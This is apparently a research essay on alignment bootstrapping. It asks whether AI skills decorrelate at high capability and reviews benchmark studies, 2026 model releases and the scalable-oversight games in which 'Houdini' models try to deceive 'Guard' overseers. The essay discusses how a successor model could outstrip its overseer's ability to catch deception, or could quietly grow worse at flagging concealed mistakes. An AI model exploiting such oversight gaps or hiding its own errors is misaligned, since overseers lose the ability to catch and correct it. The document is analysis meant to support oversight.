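The general-factor loadings estimated so far come from pools that mix weak and strong models, but alignment bootstrapping would have to rely on the strong ones. If ability differentiation holds for machines, meaning that skills correlate less strongly at higher levels of ability, then the strong models' skills are less correlated than the pooled estimates suggest. Psychologists have studied ability differentiation in people hundreds of times, but there seem to be only three direct tests in machines, and only one of them involves language models.

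### Random programs on a ring of cells

José Hernández-Orallo ran the first test in *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* (2016). He used an artificial world made of a ring of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every tick, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, each of which is one task.

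A program occupies one cell and reads only the two next to it. At every tick it can step left or right and change the cell it is on. It earns points for having 1s around it, and nearer cells count for more. Some rules help by filling the ring with 1s, while others erase whatever the program writes.

Hernández-Orallo randomly generated 400 programs, each a string of up to 20 simple instructions, and ran them all on every task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.146, and about 90% of the pairs correlated positively. Random programs seem unlikely to have general ability. The tasks correlated because a program that happens to write 1s does well under almost any rule. He then reversed the reward half of the time, so that programs had to surround themselves with 0s during those periods, and let them sense whether they were doing well. The average correlation fell to 0.004.

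Tasks can correlate simply because they reward the same thing. Nearly all AI benchmarks reward correct answers, which may explain some of the correlation between them, but a test of whether a model can mislead an overseer rewards successful deception instead.

Hernández-Orallo tested for differentiation by sorting the programs by average score and comparing the correlations in weaker and stronger groups. He gave the stronger groups harder tasks, measuring a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that could match the top 10% of programs on it. With tasks matched in this way, correlations were slightly higher among the stronger programs, the reverse of Spearman's law. He suggested that this might be a general law for machines, a "universal law of augmenting returns", since he saw no reason why an artificial agent's general ability should stop being useful.

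The effect was tiny. When he repeated the experiment for a later paper, the correlation rose by about 0.01 from the bottom of the ability range to the top, and a single factor explained 1% of the variation in scores. Because these programs had almost no general ability, we can't learn much from them about systems that have a lot of it.

### Twenty-three programs that play video games

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) also analysed programs that people had written to perform well, using results from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition. In the competition, 23 programs played 49 simple games they had not seen before. Each game had five levels, which the paper treated as separate tasks, making 245 in all. Every program tried every task five times, and its score was the share of attempts it won.

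The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and only 58% of the correlations were positive. A single factor explained 22% of the variation, compared with 66% in the study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac. The competition was meant to encourage general game players, but different entrants mostly did well at different games.

Hernández-Orallo ranked the programs by average score and calculated the average correlation among the weakest 20, then among programs 2 to 21, and so on up to the best 20. He repeated this with groups of 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5. If Spearman's law applied, correlations would fall as the groups became more able. They fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 across the whole range of ability in groups of 14 and 11, and showed no clear trend in the other four sizes. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, so the margins of error he reports are probably too narrow. The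 correlations were mostly higher in groups where ability varied more, as expected from range restriction.

Comparing all the groups on the same tasks may be unfair, because strong programs win nearly all the easy games and weak ones lose nearly all the hard games. So he gave weaker groups easier tasks and stronger groups harder ones. At first he used the games' own level numbers to measure difficulty, and little changed. The level numbers had almost no relation to how often programs won (a correlation of −0.03).

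He then estimated each task's difficulty from the results, as one minus the average success rate of all 23 programs. With this measure, the correlations tended to rise with ability. The rise was statistically significant for groups of 20 and groups of 11, but not for the other four group sizes. Among the best five programs on the hardest 53 tasks, the average correlation was about 0.13, one of the highest for any small group.

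This is weak support for a law of augmenting returns. With the new measure of difficulty, ability also varied more widely in the stronger groups, for every group size, and a wider spread raises correlations without any change in how abilities are organised. No program won any attempt at some of the tasks, so Hernández-Orallo had to add tiny random numbers to the scores to calculate correlations. Those tasks are the hardest by his measure, so the strongest groups' results contain the most noise, which lowers their correlations. He concludes only that Spearman's law did not appear, and concedes that these programs may be too weak for general ability to have reached any limit.

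### Language models by release period

The only direct evidence on language models comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. The paper is the source of the earlier figure of 90% for 19 models, but its main claim is about how the general factor changes over time. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Of these, 22 had scores on all four of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school-level maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). He divided the 22 models into four periods, the last beginning in September 2024, when developers started to release reasoning models.

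| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variation in first component | Share that shuffled scores reach 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | not given |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | not given |

In Krakauer's account, the factor was strongest when every company was using larger models and more data, and weakened when companies began to specialise in skills such as code, reasoning and tool use. Spearman's idea, by contrast, is that high ability itself weakens the correlations between skills. Later models are both more capable and built with more varied methods, so comparing periods can't separate the two explanations.

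A fall this large would matter for alignment bootstrapping whatever its cause. If every test has the same loading, the average correlations in the last three periods imply loadings of about 0.95, 0.85 and 0.66. With these loadings in the earlier calculation, the chance that a given skill gains a full standard deviation in one small step would rise from 0.5% to about 6%, and then to about 12%.

### How much four models can show

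The last period has only four models, too few to show whether the general factor has collapsed, weakened a little or stayed the same. With so few models, chance correlations are large, so even unrelated tests look related. The first component of four unrelated tests would explain 50% to 67% of the variation on average, and Krakauer's explains 64%. The average correlation of 0.43 is some evidence that the tests are still related, since unrelated tests would average about zero. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't apply his significance test to this group and calls its two-factor structure a descriptive observation.

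The fall from 92% to 80% comes from comparing eight models with seven. For a single pair of tests, a drop in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 between groups of this size is smaller than its standard error. Averaging over six pairs reduces the error somewhat, but not as much as averaging over six separate studies would, because the same few models supply all the scores.

Range restriction could explain the whole decline. Suppose general ability affects each test as it did in the second period, and the only change is that models have become more alike in general ability. If the spread of general ability shrinks to 55% of its earlier size, the average correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.73. If it shrinks to 29%, the correlation drops to 0.43.

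Krakauer's ratings of models on the general factor, from 0 to 100, suggest that the spread did shrink. In the second period, scores range from 0 (Llama 2 70B Chat) to at least 58 (GPT-4). In the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100. If a narrower spread is the whole explanation, the residuals have not grown, and the chance of a jump of a given absolute size is the same as before.

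Scores on the tests were also approaching their ceiling. Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%, and notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once the best models score near the top. Fogarty and Stankov made the same objection to intelligence tests that are too easy for able people.

When Krakauer adds the models one at a time in order of release, instead of separating them into periods, the first component always explains at least 90% of the variance. Its share peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. He argues that the early, weak models hide the later decline, and he is right that pooling models from several years inflates the factor. To correct for this, he removes each benchmark's linear trend over time, using the 19 models that also have scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. The first component's share then falls from 90% to 77%,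 but all ten correlations between the five tests remain positive, with an average of 0.71.

The first component also explains 77% of the variance in the third period when Krakauer uses these five tests. He takes the match as confirmation that the decline from 92% is real. However, the trend-free figure pools models from different periods, including the one in which he puts the factor at its peak. It's a reasonable estimate of the factor's strength among models of the same date, but it can't show that the factor used to be stronger.

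The paper's summaries don't always agree. The fall ends at 77% in some places and 64% in others, depending on the set of tests and the period. The paper also reports an effective number of dimensions, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of all the components. For all 19 models on the five tests, one section gives 1.9 and another gives 1.23. The shares in the paper's table give 1.23, which is close to a single dimension.

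Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-test analysis rotates the first component, which represents the general factor, by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer regards this rotation as his most important result and interprets it as a change in what general intelligence means for these models. But the old and new weights are almost identical (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.994). Dropping GPT-4 from the full sample rotates the component by 3.35 degrees, so a single model can easily move it in a sample this small.

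Despite these doubts, the current version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites the result as evidence that scaling has produced more specialisation rather than more generality.

### Reasoning tests against execution tests

Krakauer also removes the general factor, measured as the first component, from the scores on the five tests and correlates what remains. MATH correlates positively with GPQA Diamond (0.59), as does GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Some correlations between tests from different pairs are strongly negative, such as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution, and concludes that models gain in one partly at the expense of the other.

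Much of the negative correlation comes from the method, so it is weak evidence that a developer could trade one group of skills for another while the overall score barely moved. If you subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one on another. With five tests that contribute about equally, this forces the average correlation between remainders to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

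The grouping of the tests is more interesting than the minus signs, though difficulty might explain it. GSM8K and MATH both test maths, but GSM8K is grouped with HumanEval, and MATH with GPQA Diamond. The first pair is easier than the second. As models improve, scores on easy tests rise early and then flatten, while scores on hard tests rise late. Removing a straight-line component would therefore leave a contrast between easy and hard tests even if capability were strictly one-dimensional.

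The grouping is not very stable either. With each period's own first component removed, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond is 0.92 among seven models in the second period and 0.13 among seven in the third. Krakauer's significance test doesn't support a second factor in any of the seven sets of models he tried it on. In the trend-free scores, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are still positively correlated (0.47). Models that are good at one for their date also tend to be good at the other, so there is no trade-off in the ordinary sense.

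### Analyses that include models from 2026

*One Capability or Many?*, which uses July 2026 scores and includes many newer models and harder tests, shows no sign that the factor collapsed in late 2024. In its data, 96 model configurations have results on all 12 tests, which include Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, a set of physics problems in the style of unsolved research. Every pair of tests correlates positively, and the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variation, about the same as in Krakauer's third period. Parallel analysis supports only one factor, both before and after removing the trend in release dates.

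Removing that trend seems to weaken the factor. In the three-factor analysis, the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the shared variation before the correction and 59.6% after it. But the margin of error for this 14.9-point fall is −5.3 to 32.7 points, so even with 96 configurations, it is uncertain whether the factor weakened at all.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.72 between coding scores on SWE-bench Verified and science scores on GPQA Diamond across 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.85. The five best coding models differed by only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Because their coding scores are nearly tied, a correlation among those five would be weak evidence of how their abilities are organised.

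Broader collections of tests also give little sign of separate abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings were often as similar between two benchmarks meant to measure different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between two meant to measure the same one. However, the models varied enormously in size, and a wide range of ability tends to make rankings similar across benchmarks.

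*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) looks at individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. A router is software that decides which model should answer each query, so it helps to know whether models have different specialities. A single ability score for each model and a single difficulty score for each question predicted the results well. Adding up to eight dimensions of specialisation lowered the prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24. But the models tested included both cheap and expensive ones. The paper notes that specialisation can still matter when a router chooses among frontier models, which is closer to the situation of an overseer and its successor.

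*GIM* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It tests recent models on problems that require several kinds of thinking at once, then estimates each model's ability separately for categories such as spatial or temporal reasoning. These estimates are typically within a few tenths of a logit of the model's overall ability, and a difference of 0.3 logits changes the chance of a correct answer by at most about seven percentage points. Some models had specialities, such as temporal reasoning for Claude 4.6 Opus and puzzles for GPT 5.4 Pro. The paper attributes the generally even profiles to the design of its test, since a question that requires several abilities at once can't measure any of them separately.

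Progress at the frontier also appears to be mainly one-dimensional, at least among open models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined how the best attainable scores rise with computing power on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. The best attainable score rose clearly on the first component but stayed almost flat on the second and third. If more capable models were becoming more specialised in different directions, the range of scores on the later components might widen. The flat upper limits are mild evidence against such specialisation, although a speciality that affects only one test would hardly show up in either component.

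None of these analyses compares stronger models with weaker ones while holding the spread of ability constant. They are evidence against a broad collapse of the general factor, but they could easily have missed a moderate weakening among the strongest models.

### Data that could settle the matter

A convincing study would need many models of similar ability and tests that none of them has nearly mastered. The main obstacle is finding enough models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one correlation from 0.90 to 0.73, researchers would need about 56 independent models in each group. For a smaller fall, from 0.73 to 0.63, they would need about 450 per group. Using many pairs of tests would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of pairs, because the same models take all the tests.

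The stronger and weaker groups would also need the same spread of general ability. Researchers should use one set of tests to assign models to groups and another to compute the correlations, as Arden and Plomin did with the twins. Each group needs questions at its own level, plus some shared questions to link the two scales. Repeated runs would show how much of a model's score on each test is noise. Researchers could then check whether the residuals grow with ability, which they must do for differentiation to make large isolated jumps more likely.

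Thousands of open models already have published scores, but most descend from a few base models, and the choice of models can reverse the correlation between two tests. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and the reasoning test MuSR across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size. Another pair of tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, correlated at 0.88 or more in all seven groups of models they tried. A study of whether the general factor weakens with capability would therefore have to check several pairs of tests and several ways of choosing the models.

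AI companies may have the most suitable data, because during development they train many versions of a model that they never release, often close together in ability and date. These versions share a lot of data and code, so they would be poor evidence about AI models in general. But an overseer and its successor from the same company would also share a lot, so the variation among these versions is closer to what matters for a plan that relies on small steps.

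## Successive model releases: overall gains and gains on single tests

Outsiders can't see a company's unreleased versions, but they can compare its successive releases. For each pair, they can check how much the overall score and a single skill rose, and whether the skill rose by more than the overall score would predict. Two of Anthropic's 2026 releases, Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, seem to be good candidates for a sudden jump. In both, some skills improved far more than others, but the overall score also rose unusually fast, so neither is a clear example of a small overall gain hiding a large jump in one skill.

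### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before models with similar hacking skills became common. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from a different set of benchmarks. Its best score on that version rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of about eight points in two months. Scores for its earlier models had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about 2.3 points every two months. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five extra months of progress.

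Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the same line. It scored lower than Mythos Preview but belongs to an older series, so Anthropic had not regressed. But whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had not yet sped up progress in the Opus series.

Tests have different scales, so analysts often convert scores into months ahead of trend. They fit a trend to the best earlier scores and work out when it would have reached the new model's score. If one skill has jumped, it will be much further ahead of its trend than the overall score is. *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical review from May 2026, did this for many public tests and estimated where Mythos Preview would stand on Epoch's public index.

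| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
| --- | --- |
| Overall, Anthropic's version of the ECI | 5 to 7 |
| Overall, estimate for Epoch's ECI | about 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
| Overall, the same estimate with some better benchmarks | about 2 (range 0.3 to 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | about 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 1.2 |
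| OSWorld (operating a computer) | about 0 |
| Cybersecurity tests, pooled | 0.75 |

The largest figure in the table is the least reliable. The trend in SWE-bench Verified scores had been almost flat for nearly a year, so any improvement counted as many months of progress. OpenAI had also found that at least 82 of the test's 500 problems were faulty, which suggests a model can't fairly score much above 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. It may have memorised some solutions from its training data, although Anthropic denies this is the main reason for the improvement.

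The low figure for cybersecurity is more surprising, since hacking was the skill that had alarmed people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement was more gradual than this suggests, because Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Neither model faced active defenders, who would make a real network harder to attack.

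AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good models with success rates near one half would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. However, the success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely. AISI notes that capability can jump notably without a new release. An overseer in a bootstrapping plan would therefore have to test each checkpoint, because results for one may not hold for another with the same name.

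The newer checkpoint also changed the overall results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can exploit software flaws. The index put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead.

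The earlier review had found the two models tied, partly because some of its results came from the older checkpoint and partly because scores on several of its tests were already near the maximum. It cited CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, because a model gets credit only for crashes caused by the flaw it is given, and the prompt doesn't make that clear. Newer, harder tests separated the models clearly. I find Epoch's estimate more convincing, though its interval is wide.

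Even within cybersecurity, the gains were uneven. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting known flaws, but Epoch could not tell how much better it was at finding new ones. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

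Whether the jump in exploiting flaws was larger than the overall gain would predict depends on the index used. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead overall, so being seven months ahead in cybersecurity is hardly surprising. On Epoch's public index it was only one or two months ahead, which leaves an excess of about five months. The jump was therefore at most partly hidden, since someone who relied on the public index could have missed it, but Anthropic's index showed an unusually large step overall.

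### Claude Fable 5.2

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the ECI. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. The gap was much wider on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often a model's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for Astra.

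Models from different developers have different strengths for many reasons, so this comparison reveals little about what changes from one release to the next. Anthropic's previous Fable model, Fable 5.1, is a better baseline. It scored 166 on the ECI and 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. The best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The eight-point gain from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 equals about seven months of progress at that rate, so the overall gain was not small.

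The effort settings also differ, with Fable 5.2 doing the freelance projects at "high" and the other models at their highest available setting. More effort usually improves results, so the table probably understates the gain, but only a test at equal settings could confirm this.

Percentage points also exaggerate gains in the steep middle of a score curve. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a model's successes to its failures, correct for this if the curve is logistic. The next table shows log-odds gains for the 11 tests in Anthropic's list that all three of its general-access models took. Opus 5.5, released between the two Fable models, scored 169 on the ECI.

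| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gain, Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | Gain, Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDojo Sim (controlling robots) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 64.4% | 73.4% | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 0.22 | 1.17 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
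| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| WANDR (searching) | 68.7% | 72.3% | 82.1% | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects, rubric score) | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.1% | −0.01 | 0.20 |

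From Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the median gain across tests is 0.74 in log-odds. A gain of that size would have raised the Remote Labor Index score by about 13 points, from 17.9% to about 31%. The score actually rose by 23 points, about ten more than the median gain would produce. Robot control and chart reading scores rose even more in log-odds, and no test score fell.

The smaller step, from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, is more relevant to alignment bootstrapping. The ECI rose by only three points and the median gain was 0.25, but chart reading gained 0.80, more than three times the median. The rubric score for office projects did not improve, although the Elo score on the same test rose by 131 points. The standard deviation of the gains was about 70% of the average gain, compared with about 50% for the larger step. Partly independent skills would produce this pattern, as in the earlier calculation.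 However, this compares only two steps, and both start from Fable 5.1.

A skill can also improve quickly for several releases in a row. *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports that the Terminal-Bench-Science score rose from 24.7% to 52.6% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its next rise, to 74.6%, was large compared with the typical test but smaller than the previous one. An overseer who tracked this skill separately would have had some warning of the second rise.

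A higher Remote Labor Index score doesn't guarantee a similar gain in other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### GPT-6 Astra: skills that fell while the overall score rose

OpenAI's step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in September was smaller. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published when Astra came out, gives ECI scores of 162 for Sol and 166 for Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53 on its separate Intelligence Index, six points above Sol.

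Astra got worse at some skills. It dropped about 45 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, so it should win about 44% of comparisons with its predecessor. On the coding test DeepSWE, it fell from 72% to 68%. Yet it gained about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which also tests office work but in projects that last for weeks. Its analysis improved, but the presentation of its work got worse.

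Part of the fall may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability. Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, and might do better if it worked for longer. Users still get worse results, whatever the cause.

Of these cases, the same release comes closest to showing a large change within a modest overall gain. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. This rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. In log-odds, the change is 2.4, about three times the gain on Terminal-Bench v4.0, where the score rose from 40% to 59%.

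Admitting ignorance is partly a habit, and a developer can train it without making a model generally more capable. The habit improved here, but the precedent is worrying because a habit of concealing mistakes could presumably worsen just as fast.

Falling skills are a problem for bootstrapping too, because the successor becomes the overseer in the next round. If its overall score has risen but its ability to detect deception has fallen, it may be a worse overseer than its predecessor.

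### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about sudden jumps goes back to at least 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size up.

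Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. If only a perfect answer counts, a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. When they gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

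The reply explains many of the curves, but the jumps can still be harmful because sometimes an all-or-nothing outcome is what matters, such as whether an overseer catches a deception.

Neither paper is strong evidence about small overall gains, because the models they compared often differed greatly in size. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each was roughly eight or nine times the size of the one before. A skill that first appears in the larger of two such models comes with a large overall gain.

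In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found that random variation between training runs can also produce jumps, a cause that neither side had emphasised. They trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting values. On some tasks, a copy usually either learned the skill or failed almost completely. The share of copies that learned it rose gradually with model size. But anyone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on chance.

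In bootstrapping, a successor could therefore differ from its overseer in one important skill simply because of its random seed. Large models are too expensive for developers to train dozens of copies and see which skills vary. But these experiments mostly used small models and artificial tasks, and nobody knows how often this happens in frontier models.

The difficulty of a test can make a jump in skill appear or hide it. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won only 20% of runs and most of the others won almost none. Someone who tested only at the basic difficulty would therefore report a dramatic jump, but would have found little success among most models at the hardest.

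### Striking jumps get reported

All these cases are well known partly because they are striking. People who examine hundreds of test results and discuss the few largest gains will find impressive jumps even if most releases improve evenly.

Fable 5.2's gain in robot control, for example, was 1.9 standard deviations above its average gain across the 11 tests. This isn't exceptional, because the largest of 11 random draws from a bell curve is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The Remote Labor Index gain, at 0.9 standard deviations, is close to what one would expect for the third largest of the 11. It stands out because freelance work is interesting and the score more than doubled. The gains may still be real and important, but they aren't evidence of a special process that affected only those skills.

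Companies also choose what to announce. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had highlighted Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The organisation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with one set-up and 62.7% with its standard one. This 37-point difference between two tests of the same model is larger than most of the gains between releases described here. OpenAI published no Astra result for GDPval, the dataset it had created and on which Artificial Analysis based the test that showed a decline. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving it out, but someone who read only the announcement would get a more favourable impression of the model.

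Benchmark designers add to the bias. They tend to write tests that current models fail, since easy tests don't distinguish between models. Scores on these tests can rise a lot but can't fall much. When a test becomes too easy, developers stop running it, so a later decline in that skill could go unnoticed.

Selection can also hide jumps, because people can report a sudden gain only in a skill tested before and after the release. None of the 11 tests in the table measures a model's ability to deceive, detect deception or recognise when it is being tested. So the public record probably makes jumps in tested skills look more common than they are, and contains little information about the skills that matter most for oversight.

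### What a fair count would need

*How good is Mythos?* is useful because it includes the dull results as well as the exciting ones, but it covers only one release. To find out how often skills jump, researchers would have to analyze many releases in a similar way and set the rules before seeing the scores.

Researchers would first choose the pairs of models, perhaps every pair of successive releases from each large developer over two years, along with any checkpoints they could get. Every model would take the same tests, with the same tools, effort setting and budget. The tests would have to cover some skills that nobody expects to change.

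The researchers would also need an overall score that leaves out the test in question. Otherwise a jump in one skill also raises the overall score, which makes the jump look smaller by comparison. This can matter even for a broad index. *How good is Mythos?* found that removing SWE-bench Pro alone lowered its estimate of Mythos Preview's ECI by 0.9 points, and many neighbouring models differ by only two or three points.

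Overall scores are uncertain by about that much. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a couple of weeks earlier, scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the true difference between the models could be close to zero or as large as five points. Scores also change when Epoch adds results. Lee's figures were 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra, but by late October they had risen to 166 and 169.

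Running each test several times would show how much of each gain is noise. Researchers could then estimate how much each skill normally rises for a given overall gain, and count the skills that rise by more than this plus a margin set in advance. They would also have to count unexpected falls, and exclude tests on which either model scored near zero or near the maximum.

Comparing 30 pairs of models on 20 tests would give 600 gains. By the earlier calculations, a given skill has about a 0.5%, 3% or 8% chance of gaining a full standard deviation in a small step, depending on the loading. That would mean about 3, 18 or 48 such jumps among the 600 gains. Jumps may cluster within a release, which would make the count less precise, but even a rough count should distinguish 3 from 48.

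## Experiments with weaker overseers and stronger deceivers

The release comparisons contain no tests of deception. Researchers have studied it by having language models play games in which one side tries to mislead and the other tries to catch it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how models' skill at each side of such games changes as they become more capable. They then calculated when a chain of small steps would work, with each model overseeing a slightly more capable one. They estimate that in three of their four games, trusted models would successfully oversee a model 400 Elo points more capable less than 14% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate steps. In their theory, small steps help mainly when the game favours the overseer to begin with.

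### From general capability to skill in a game

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the system it oversees the Houdini. Models play both roles against one another, and each gets one Elo score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The scores predict who will win:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Here H and G are the two players' scores in that game.

For general capability, the researchers use models' Elo scores from LMArena. They assume that a model's score in a game depends on this general score, g, in three stages:

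- Below some level g₁, the game score stays at a floor, because the model can't really play.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the game score rises by m points for every point of general score.
- Above g₂, it stays at a ceiling, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

Guards (the overseers) and Houdinis (the deceivers) have separate lines relating general capability to skill at the oversight game, each with its own floor, slope and ceiling. The floor exists because some players are too weak for extra general capability to help, just as even a bright toddler loses at chess. The ceiling exists because a player can run out of room to improve, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

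The slope, m, matters as much as the size of the overall step. Suppose a successor's general score is 400 points above its overseer's, and equally capable models would be evenly matched in the game. If m is 0.5 for both roles, the overseer is 200 points behind in the game and has about a 24% chance of winning. If m is 2, it is 800 points behind and has about a 1% chance.

Engels and colleagues assume that one general score drives every game score, so they can't say how often a skill jumps by itself. Their model treats any departure from that relationship as noise, but some of that noise could be changes in a single skill that the general score misses.

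The researchers first checked the three-stage shape on a version of Nim. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The perfect strategy is to leave a multiple of five whenever possible. They asked language models to write programs that play the game, then ran the programs against one another. As expected, scores were flat among the weakest models, rose through the middle, and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy. The fit was looser for weak models, possibly because LMArena votes partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model is.

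Nim is an easy test of this theory because it has a simple perfect strategy, so skill at the game must have a ceiling. Nobody knows whether skill at deception has a ceiling, or how far above current models' skill it might be.

### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games.

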